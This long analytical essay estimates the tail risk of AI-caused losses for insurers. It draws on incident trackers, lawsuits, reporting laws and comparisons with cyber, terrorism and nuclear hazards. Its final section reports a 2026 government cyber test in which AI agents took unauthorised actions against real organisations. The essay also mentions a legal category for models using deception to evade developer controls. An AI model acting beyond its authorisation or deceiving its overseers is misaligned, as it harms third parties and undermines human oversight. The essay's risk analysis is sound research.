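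The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the incidents in the AI Incident Database but adds no events of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version, in which a language model summarised the reports of each incident and listed the harms. The model then rated each harm in a separate step, without the reporters' commentary, because the commentary had been causing errors. The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

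*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident is rated on ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This gives 30 ratings per incident but no total loss.

Lawsuits can eventually supply amounts in dollars. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that deploy AI, which are the clients of insurance brokers, barely appear in the study's data. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and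 2025. The two lawsuit totals are so far apart that they must come from different periods or different rules for inclusion, and any frequency estimated from them depends on those rules.

The rules also determine whether a billion-dollar AI loss has already happened. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) recounts that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. The settlement exceeds the insurer's $1 billion level, but it arose from how the company obtained training data, not from a failure of its models.

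### Ratings without distances

A rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 3, but nobody has defined by how much. Mylius also does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The smoothness penalty depends on how fast ln Q changes with x, so an analyst who applies it to ratings has to invent the distances between them.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports severity ratings for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from the AI Incident Database: 33 negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe. So 56% are at least minor and 4% are at least substantial, a 14-fold drop in one step. If an analyst assumes that the exceedance probability keeps falling exponentially, the estimate for severe incidents depends on how far the severe level is from the substantial level.

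| Distance from substantial to severe, compared with the distance from minor to substantial | Estimated share of incidents that are at least severe |
|---|---|
| Half as far | 1.1% |
| Equally far | 0.29% |
| Twice as far | 0.02% |

The three estimates differ by a factor of about 50, although they use the same counts and the same smooth curve. When Abraham and colleagues looked for trends, they weighted the four levels 1, 3, 10 and 50. The number of incidents showed no trend, but the weighted total showed a weak upward one (p = 0.078). Other weights might strengthen or remove it.

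Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across the levels, which avoids treating the ratings as amounts. Environmental harm scores highest on their combined indices because almost every incident is at the bottom level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring categories may deserve a closer look, but they caution that a high value does not mean greater severity.

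Ratings would be more useful if each level had fixed dollar limits. The analyst could then replace Q(xᵢ) in the likelihood with the area under Q between the limits of that incident's level, and the smoothness prior would work as before. The result would still be coarse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey with a scale partly adapted from Mylius's, defines a severe financial loss as $100 million to $10 billion. The insurer's $1 billion threshold is inside that range, so even a complete record of severe losses would not show how many exceeded $1 billion.

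The lowest rating on the scale, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In the Fort Collins rainfall record, zeros and tied values forced analysts to discard most of the data, and on this scale every incident is tied with many others.

### Fatal crashes with low ratings

In the autonomous vehicle data, 72 of the 75 incidents (96%) are rated negligible or minor. The ratings measure impact on national security, so a low rating does not mean that a crash was mild. Abraham and colleagues used that field because they had no standard scale of crash severity for these incidents. They point out that neither the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 nor the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 was rated severe.

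The three substantial incidents are a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Neither fatal crash is among them, though both would be near the top of a scale of physical harm. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how often autonomous vehicles kill people, and a density fitted to these ratings would have the wrong incidents in its tail.

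Ratings can contain errors even when they measure the right kind of harm. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the language model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is accurate enough for sorting incidents, but may not be for counting the rarest class, where a few mistakes can outnumber the true cases.

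### Press coverage and the missing number of uses

California's collision reports provide a rare check on incident records based on news reports. Companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so each explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199.

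After Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, press coverage rose sharply and the database showed more incidents, while Cruise's reported collisions fell almost to zero.

Press attention can also change the apparent shape of the tail. Suppose AI losses have a tail index of 1, and the chance that a journalist reports a loss rises tenfold for every hundredfold increase in its size. The reported losses then have a tail index of 0.5. An analyst who uses them to extrapolate from $10 million to $1 billion will divide the exceedance probability by 10 instead of 100. The distortion must stop at some size, because the chance of a report cannot exceed 1, but analysts cannot tell from the record what that size is. A smoothness prior does not correct the distortion, because the distorted density is as smooth as the true one.

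Confidential or misfiled losses also distort the record. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that AI is not among the top 20 causes in the insurer Allianz's claims data. Allianz explains that many AI losses are recorded under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them.

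Outside a few regulated uses, nobody knows how often people use AI systems, so analysts cannot turn incident counts into rates. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of stars on eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars may roughly indicate how widely available the tools are, but they do not measure the number of deepfakes. The count of incidents could double because the tools became more harmful, because twice as many people used them, or because journalists became more interested.

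### If none of the 1,498 incidents had been catastrophic

An analyst could count catastrophes using the tracker's ratings instead of estimating the density. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten are rated 5. Taken literally, these ratings imply that 0.67% of incidents are financial catastrophes.

Ten separate AI incidents are unlikely to have each caused a catastrophic financial loss, which a related scale used by MIT FutureTech defines as at least $100 billion. The tracker may use a lower threshold, or the language model may have misrated some incidents. If it wrongly gave a 5 to 0.5% of the other incidents, those errors would account for about seven of the ten.

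If a careful review moved all ten to lower levels, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 3/1,498, or 0.2% per incident. At an assumed 400 incidents a year, this allows up to 0.8 catastrophes a year, or a chance of up to 55% of at least one in any given year. The assumed rate is realistic. TechRound reports that 346 incidents were logged in 2025, and the database grew from about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,498 in June 2026, or about 450 a year.

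The annual bound depends on the length of observation more than on the number of incidents. At 400 incidents a year, 1,498 incidents represent 3.7 years of observation, and 3 divided by 3.7 is 0.8. If the editors split every incident into ten, the bound per incident would fall to 0.02%, but there would be 4,000 incidents a year, so the annual bound would still be 0.8.

Database editors have to decide what counts as one incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. The database could record this as one incident or as millions. Each image might have a severity of 2 or 3, while the whole episode would reach 4 or 5, so the choice changes the severity distribution as well as the number of incidents.

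The annual bound also assumes that catastrophes become more frequent in proportion to recorded incidents. If they instead arrive at a steady rate, and ten years have passed without one, the bound is 3/10, or 0.3 a year. A record without catastrophes cannot show which assumption is right.

### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers who sell policies for risks with little history have an advantage over someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because a policy has a limit above which the insurer pays nothing more. Suppose a policy covers the part of each loss between $10 million and $100 million. As before, 4% of incidents cause losses above $10 million, and the tail beyond that is a power law. The table gives the average payout per incident for three values of the tail index.

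| Tail index | Chance that an incident exceeds $1 billion | Average payout per incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 250 | $1.7 million |
| 1 | 1 in 2,500 | $920,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | $360,000 |

The chance of a billion-dollar loss varies by a factor of 1,000, but the payout varies by a factor of less than five. An insurer can allow for that uncertainty in the payout by charging a higher premium and adjusting it as claims arrive. This works because the policy limit leaves the catastrophic part of the loss to the policyholder, the victims or the state. A workable premium is therefore not evidence that the insurer knows how likely a catastrophe is.

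Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, make the fullest case for pricing AI agents without past claims. They argue that businesses currently either bear the losses from agents' mistakes themselves or pay people to check the agents' work, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Their method prices one task at a time from the log of the agent's actions and the value of what those actions could damage. The expected payout depends on

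claim probability × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. Two further factors reduce it, for the share that the customer retains and for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss.

On 25,000 simulated tasks, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same premium. Experts reviewed 300 of its loss labels and accepted 295. In 1,000 logs from real coding agents, using the same information to decide which actions a person should review reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

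These results are weaker than they look because the loss labels came from documented rules, not from claims an insurer had paid. The small pricing error shows that the method can recover losses defined by such rules. Researchers could check the risk score against actual task failures in 5,000 coding logs. The score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues used 10,037 security incidents from another database to check that their categories of loss were broad enough, but those incidents are also proxy data.

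Xu and colleagues' theorem on how much data their method needs assumes that losses have a maximum, and the required number of tasks grows with the fourth power of that maximum. If the largest possible loss rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the required number of tasks under this formula rises 10,000-fold. The theorem also requires agents with a narrow role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself.

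Failures that hit many customers at once are another obstacle. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that costs the insurer $1 million per policy, and the average cost in other years is $10,000 per policy. The expected cost is then about $20,000 per policy, but by Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average cost per policy stays near $100,000 however many policies the insurer sells. Xu and colleagues recommend exclusions, limits, reinsurance or a public backstop for such losses.

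For now, insurers use indirect evidence. Panos Leledakis, who trains financial advisers, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that colleagues in the industry are considering a company's AI policies, access controls and staff training, but that these are not yet standard criteria. CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses, sets out a framework in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that includes the attacker, the method, the shared technology that fails and the resulting loss. A scenario built this way gives an insurer an amount to hold in reserve, but somebody still has to judge how probable the scenario is.

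### Mandatory reports in California and New York

New reporting laws will reduce the dependence on journalists, though only for a narrow class of events. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
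- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of system and sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, but its definition of a serious incident also depends mainly on harm that has already occurred.

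Gomez and colleagues give the Californian threshold as more than $1 billion in property damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The largest of the insurer's 50 losses was $20 million, so no developer would have to report any of them because of its size. The laws will therefore add almost no data on the bulk of the severity distribution, the part that a smoothness prior can estimate. According to Gomez and colleagues' analysis, SB 53 also has no provision for adding up small harms with a common cause.

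The laws could give a more reliable count of the largest events, but a count of zero will tell us little for many years. One year without a reported catastrophe gives an upper bound of three catastrophes a year, and ten years without one lower the bound to 0.3. Reports of deception may be more useful, because they do not require anyone to have been harmed. If developers also disclosed how much they had used each model, analysts could calculate how often this warning sign appears and whether it is becoming more common.

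Better data for density estimation would require a much lower threshold. The European Union's rules on computer failures at financial firms include a €100,000 threshold for financial impact and require firms to combine incidents that share a cause. A similar rule for AI would probably cover more than half of the insurer's list. If it also required companies to report how much they use their systems, as California does for autonomous vehicles, analysts could estimate frequency as well as severity.

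## Extrapolating from small losses to large ones in older hazards

Even a complete record of AI losses above €100,000 would consist mostly of small losses, and the insurer would still have to extrapolate from them to a loss of $1 billion. Analysts of older hazards have had the same problem, though they had longer records. In several cases the extreme event has already happened, so we can check whether it could have been predicted from the smaller ones.

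### Cyber catastrophes and smaller cyber events

Insurers that cover cyberattacks and software failures are in nearly the same position as our insurer. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each with an economic loss of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to fit a curve, so the researchers added "cyber kittens", events that hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion. They used a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, and identified more than 150 events behind more than 5,000 claims.

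They found that each tenfold increase in size cuts the probability of an event at least that large by a factor of five to seven. The fitted density falls as x to the power −1.74, so this exceedance probability falls as x to the power −0.74, and 10^0.74 is 5.5. (One equation in the paper has −1.74 where it should have −0.74, but its numerical result is right.) Factors of five and seven correspond to tail indices of 0.70 and 0.85. With an index below 1, the mean is infinite unless something limits the size of an event, and Bialek and colleagues' formula for ℓ also fails. Even with a limit, the mean depends heavily on where the limit is. At an index of 0.74, raising a high limit tenfold raises the mean by about 80%.

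This index describes numbers of victims, not dollars. Claims cover only the insured part of a loss, and many were still open, so Henderson and colleagues ranked events by how many organisations had claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. The ranking looks sensible, since the four known catastrophes in the data came first, second, third and seventh. But converting it to dollars requires knowing how losses grow with the number of victims. If the two are proportional, a loss 100 times larger is 30 times rarer. If losses grow as the number of victims to the power 0.7, it is 130 times rarer, and the mean loss is finite. If the power is 1.3, it is only 14 times rarer. We can't tell which power is right from the four catastrophes, because the most expensive was only $1.7 billion.

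The study's main forecast is that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit data breach, the largest in the claims, will happen about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The researchers resampled their events 10,000 times, calculated a return period (the average wait between such events) for each sample, and averaged these to get 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging return periods understates the risk. If 20 years and 392 years are equally likely, their average is 206 years, but the chance of an event next year is the average of 1/20 and 1/392, or about 1 in 38. If the study's 10,000 return periods follow a lognormal distribution, half of them are below about 65 years and the average annual probability is about 1 in 20.

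Henderson and colleagues also compared a less extreme forecast with history. Their model predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. Taking MOVEit's loss as $1 billion, they count nine such events in the 28 years from 1998. If the forecast were right, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. They reply that 82% of the losses on the list came before 2005, and that only one later event was ten times as costly as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike failure. One event in about 20 years agrees with the forecast, but they get that agreement only by both starting the count later and raising the threshold from $10 billion to $17 billion. If the hazard did change after 2004, only about 20 years of the 30-year record are useful.

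### The Venezuelan storm of 1999

In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. The resulting landslides and floods killed an estimated 30,000 people. *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates* (Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi, 2023) reproduces earlier estimates of how often this much rain should fall in a day. The Gumbel model fixes ξ at zero, while the generalised extreme value model estimates ξ from the annual maxima.

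| Method | Model | Return period without the 1999 data | With the 1999 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Gumbel | 17.6 million years | 737,000 years |
| Maximum likelihood | Generalised extreme value | 4,280 years | 302 years |
| Bayesian | Gumbel | 2.17 million years | 233,000 years |
| Bayesian | Generalised extreme value | 660 years | 177 years |

Shen and colleagues blame the failure to anticipate the storm on simple non-Bayesian methods. The table only partly supports this. Without the 1999 data, switching to a Bayesian method shortens the estimated return period by a factor of six to eight, but estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero shortens the maximum likelihood estimate by a factor of about 4,100. The Gumbel-tail forecasts for language models also fix ξ at zero, although on a different scale.

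A 660-year event has about a 7% chance of happening in the record's 49 years, which is unusual but not shocking. A 4,280-year event has about a 1% chance. A 2003 analysis by Coles and Pericchi found the storm even less surprising, because it used a seasonal model and all the available data as well as Bayesian methods. But that analysis came after the storm, and statisticians chose this rainfall record because a disaster had happened there.

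Analysts can also account for uncertainty in the parameters without a prior. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) applies corrected likelihood intervals to the same rainfall data, and its simulations suggest that these intervals work better than the standard ones.

The storm may also have been a different kind of event. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes a study by Süveges and Davison that sorted the extreme rainfall into three types. The 1999 storm belonged to a type with long wet periods and a heavy tail, whereas most of the other large rainfalls came from local convection. A curve fitted to all of them together would mostly describe convective rain rather than the type that produced the 1999 storm.

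### Averaging over uncertain parameters

A Bayesian method usually gives a higher tail probability than maximum likelihood because it averages over every plausible set of parameters instead of using only the best-fitting set.

With a tail index of 1, the insurer's chance of a billion-dollar loss was 1 in 2,500 per incident. If the index is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the estimated chance changes. It is 1 in 250 if the index is 0.5 and 1 in 25,000 if the index is 1.5, which averages to about 1 in 500. Uncertainty about the index therefore makes the estimate five times higher for a billion-dollar loss and 50 times higher for a $100 billion loss.

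This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average input. The exceedance probability 100^(−a) is convex in a, so lowering a by some amount raises the probability more than raising a by the same amount reduces it.

Shen and colleagues also work through the exponential distribution. If n losses have an average of x̄, maximum likelihood gives an exceedance probability of e^(−x/x̄). With a standard vague prior on the true mean, the Bayesian answer is

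(1 + x/(n x̄))^(−n)

The averaged distribution has a power-law tail with index n, the number of losses, although every distribution in the average is exponential. With 50 losses, its probability of a loss more than ten times the mean is 2.4 times the maximum likelihood estimate. The ratio rises to 24 at 20 times the mean and to more than four million at 50 times the mean.

The same inequality applies to a smoothness prior, because the density is an exponential of −φ, which is convex in φ. If φ at some point in the tail is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below its central value, the average density there is 3.8 times the density at the central value. The inequality also explains the problem with the 206-year figure, because a return period is one divided by a probability, and that reciprocal is also convex.

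Shen and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian estimate is always higher, but this is too strong. Jensen's inequality compares the average probability with the probability at the average parameter, which need not be the maximum likelihood value. If the maximum likelihood index were 1, an insurer whose prior allowed only indices above 2 would get a lower Bayesian estimate. Averaging also doesn't correct a bad choice of model. The Bayesian Gumbel estimate for Venezuela was still more than two million years.

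### An attack on the scale of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, according to the terrorism database used in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013). The next deadliest event killed about 500. The paper uses the 13,274 other deadly attacks in the database to estimate the probability of at least one attack as large as the one in New York between 1968 and 2007.

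A simple version of Clauset and Woodard's calculation uses the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The fitted tail index is 1.4, so the chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people, as the September 11 attack in New York did, is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%. Their full method resamples the data to allow for uncertainty in the index. It gave 30% when the tail was fixed to start at ten deaths. When the starting point was also estimated, it gave 35%, with a 90% interval of 18% to 67%. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave 19% (a stretched exponential) and 11% (a lognormal). Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

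The journal published several comments on the paper. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted a generalised Pareto distribution above three thresholds. As the threshold rose from 10 deaths to 100, the estimated ξ fell from 0.56 to −0.03 and the estimated probability of the 11 September attack fell from 9% to almost zero. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 11 September.

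Mohler (2013), in a comment with the same title, explains how the original method could overlook the far tail. The method chooses the start of the tail to minimize the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. Far into the tail, the fitted and observed probabilities of a larger event are both tiny, so even a large relative error there barely affects that gap. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard's power law gave a 37% chance of an event this large. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%, although only 43 attacks lay above that point.

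The stated uncertainty may also be too small. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data in six set-ups. In two of them, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that a flexible curve can overfit when a high threshold leaves few events to fit. They also prefer the power law because it was the only one of these models with published mechanisms to explain how it could arise in terrorism. But they accept that there is no clear statistical rule for choosing the threshold or for comparing models fitted to different amounts of data.

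Reich and Porter's highest threshold gives a probability of at most 0.2% for an attack that happened. That attack may have been of a different kind from the other 33 above the threshold, or the fitted tail may have been too light. Either way, an analyst who had used only those 33 attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

A forecast also depends on how often attacks occur, not just on the shape of the tail. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard's power law gave a 12% chance of another such attack if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. Schoenberg (2013) adds that predictions about people can change what those people do, which is not a problem for predictions of earthquakes.

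### Human extinction through war

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, extrapolates much further. It uses estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. The share in the worst year was just under 1%, so extinction would be about 100 times worse than anything in the data. The post first fits 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median annual probability of extinction across these fits was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have been almost certain to go extinct during those six centuries.

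The author then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail. The table shows the results beside Reich and Porter's.

| Event | Data fitted | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with at least 2,749 deaths, 1968–2007 | 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths | 9% |
| | 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths | 1% |
| | 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths | Almost 0 |
| Extinction through conflict, per year | Worst 48% of years | 0.012% |
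| | Years in which more than 0.1% of people died | 0.001% |
| | Worst 32 years | 9 in a trillion |

The 0.012% agrees with Stephen Clare's earlier estimate of a 0.95% risk between 2023 and 2099. The author prefers the much lower figures because they come from the years most like an extinction, and concludes that the risk is astronomically low without extraordinary evidence to the contrary.

The 32 years are not 32 independent observations. The deadliest years in the data are from the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, but only because the author corrected for missing records, which multiplied the recorded deaths of the 1630s by about 12. The compiler of the data, who supplied the correction, called it little better than a wild guess. Without it, the deadliest years would be those of the two world wars.

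A power law extrapolated from the worst 32 years must have a tail index of about 4.4 to match the author's annual risk of 9 in a trillion. If those years carry only as much information as three independent ones, the standard error of the index is about 2.5. An index one standard error lower gives an annual risk of about 4 in a million, which is still small but more than 400,000 times the author's figure.

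### Dragon kings in the nuclear record

In those two examples, the tail became lighter further out, but some researchers argue that in other hazards it becomes heavier. The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an event that has a different cause from the rest and is larger than a power law fitted to them would predict. The idea came from stock market falls. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), the largest falls were 10 to 100 times as frequent as an extrapolation from the others predicted.

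In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) looked for such events among 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including $6 million for each death. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the tail index was about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. They estimated the expected damage at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher.

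Their evidence for dragon kings is strongest for radiation. On a logarithmic scale of the amount released, 15 accidents scored above 3.5. Eleven of these roughly followed a power law, but Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym formed a cluster between 7 and 8. A model with a separate bell curve for the cluster fitted significantly better than a power law alone (p = 0.04). The evidence is weaker for cost, where a test of the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of about 0.1.

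A power law fitted to the smaller releases predicts that 8% of the 15 accidents, or 1.2, would be above 7, but there were four. However, the slope has a large standard error. If it is one standard error shallower, the prediction rises to 3.4, which is close to the observed number.

The result also depends on the test. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies several tests to the same radiation data. The separate bell curve gives p = 0.01 for the top 15 accidents, another test gives 0.13, and a third finds no outliers. The paper argues that the bell curve suits a tight cluster best, and its simulations support this, but an analyst has to see the cluster before choosing that test. The paper also shows that false dragon kings can appear easily. Tests designed to give false alarms 10% of the time gave them 30% to 50% of the time in samples of 30 that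 had no outliers but a somewhat heavier tail than the test assumed. In half of such samples, even a powerful test did not detect that the assumed tail was wrong.

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, make a broader objection, calling dragon kings "a model dependent feature". In an earlier study, which fitted a Pareto distribution to all large American catastrophe claims from the 1990s, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake looked like outliers. Janczura and Weron used claims from 1990 to 2004 and fitted a power law, with an index of 0.97, only to the upper tail. Neither event was an outlier under this fit, nor was the attack on the World Trade Center. Falls in the NASDAQ stock index gave a similar result. Almost all of the largest tenth looked exceptional when they fitted one curve to all the falls, but none did when they fitted the same type of curve only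 to the tail.

This objection weakens the claim that the largest events have separate causes, but it does not make extrapolation from small events more reliable. The curve that made Hurricane Andrew an outlier predicted large losses poorly, whether or not Andrew was a dragon king. These tests also work only after the exceptional events have happened. The insurer has no loss above $20 million, so it cannot test for a separate class of billion-dollar failures.

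### How AI failures compare

Cyber events probably have the most in common with AI failures. Many organisations depend on the same software, so one faulty update can harm all of them, as in the CrowdStrike failure. Many firms also depend on the same AI model. Both hazards, like terrorism, involve people who look for weaknesses, so the frequency of attempts can change quickly. Henderson and colleagues suggest that responding to an attack may limit its size. During the NotPetya attack, for example, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers. Users could also switch off a faulty AI model if they noticed the failure in time.

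Nuclear plant operators, like AI developers, learn from accidents. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the median damage from accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures may prevent moderate accidents but not extreme ones. If AI developers mainly fix the failures they see most often, the insurer's typical loss could fall while the chance of a billion-dollar loss stayed the same or rose.

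Rainfall has much less in common with AI. Gauges measure every storm on the same scale, and the physics of rain stays the same, whereas AI changes as companies release new products.

The insurer could use the tail index of one of these hazards instead of estimating its own from two losses above $10 million. The table applies each index to the 4% of the insurer's losses that exceed $10 million, at a rate of ten incidents a year.

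| Source of the index | Tail index | Chance that an incident exceeds $1 billion | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | 0.55 | 1 in 315 | 31 years |
| Cyber events | 0.74 | 1 in 750 | 75 years |
| American catastrophe claims | 0.97 | 1 in 2,200 | 220 years |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1,600 years |

The waits differ by a factor of about 50. The cyber and terrorism figures also depend on dollar losses following the same power law as victims or deaths. The cyber index is the most natural choice for an insurer of AI failures, but it comes from only five years of claims, and far more large events have occurred since 1998 than were forecast from it.

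## Jumps, shared causes and changing systems

An insurer that borrows a tail index from cyber events assumes that future AI failures will have the same kinds of causes as past ones, will happen independently, and will come from systems that stay much the same. The formulas for smoothness priors depend on the same assumptions. AI systems can violate these assumptions by failing in a new way, crossing a threshold, failing together, or changing after the insurer collects its data.

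### Kinds of failure seen only once

Suppose the insurer sorts its 50 incidents by cause and finds 15 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other six account for the remaining 38 incidents. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents:

6 / 50 = 12%

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War. To see why it works, the insurer can set aside one incident at a time and check whether the other 49 include its kind. Six of the 50 incidents will be new, because their kinds occurred only once. The calculation needs no continuous scale and no assumption about smoothness.

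Orlitsky and his students tested the Good–Turing formula on more than 50,000 terrorist attacks between 1992 and 2010. He told the National Academies workshop that its predictions for cities with few or no attacks in the previous year agreed well with what happened.

With 50 incidents the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which uses Good–Turing to study facts that appear only once in training data, gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 95% confidence, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the error at no more than

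1/N + 2.42 √(ln 80 / N)

This is 74 percentage points for 50 incidents and 13 points for the 1,498 in the MIT tracker. The guarantee has to cover the worst case. A standard large-sample formula gives the insurer a standard error of about 7 points, but the true chance could still easily be 3% or 25%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the insurer sorts incidents. If it used only "software error" and "human error", it would probably have no category with exactly one incident, and the estimate would be zero. If it described every incident in full detail, all 50 would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the same effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. They began with 14 activities, divided them by the tilt of the sensor to get 44 states, then by intensity of movement to get 78. Each division raised the estimated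 share of real use for which the system had too little data.

Good–Turing gives no information about severity. With a tail index of 1, each of the insurer's familiar incidents has a 1 in 2,500 (0.04%) chance of costing more than $1 billion. If 12% of future incidents are of new kinds and one in 100 of those costs that much, the new kinds add 0.12%, three times the familiar risk. If only one in 10,000 of the new incidents costs that much, they add almost nothing. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, but nobody can choose a weight for a failure that hasn't been imagined.

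The insurer has a little evidence on this, because each of its 15 kinds of failure was new when it first occurred. None of those 15 first incidents cost more than $1 billion, which gives an upper bound of 18% on the probability that the first incident of a new kind will cost more than that. This bound is too low if common kinds of failure tend to appear early and rare ones are more severe.

### The July 2026 test

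In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a new kind of failure. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm. It described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", and had not anticipated its severity.

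The overall rate of 8% combines models with very different observed rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs came from its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of 21%. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%.

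The runs were not independent either. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, but most belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. Some runs also shared a faulty task description, which led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. Treating the 19 actions as independent failures would greatly overstate how much the test revealed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

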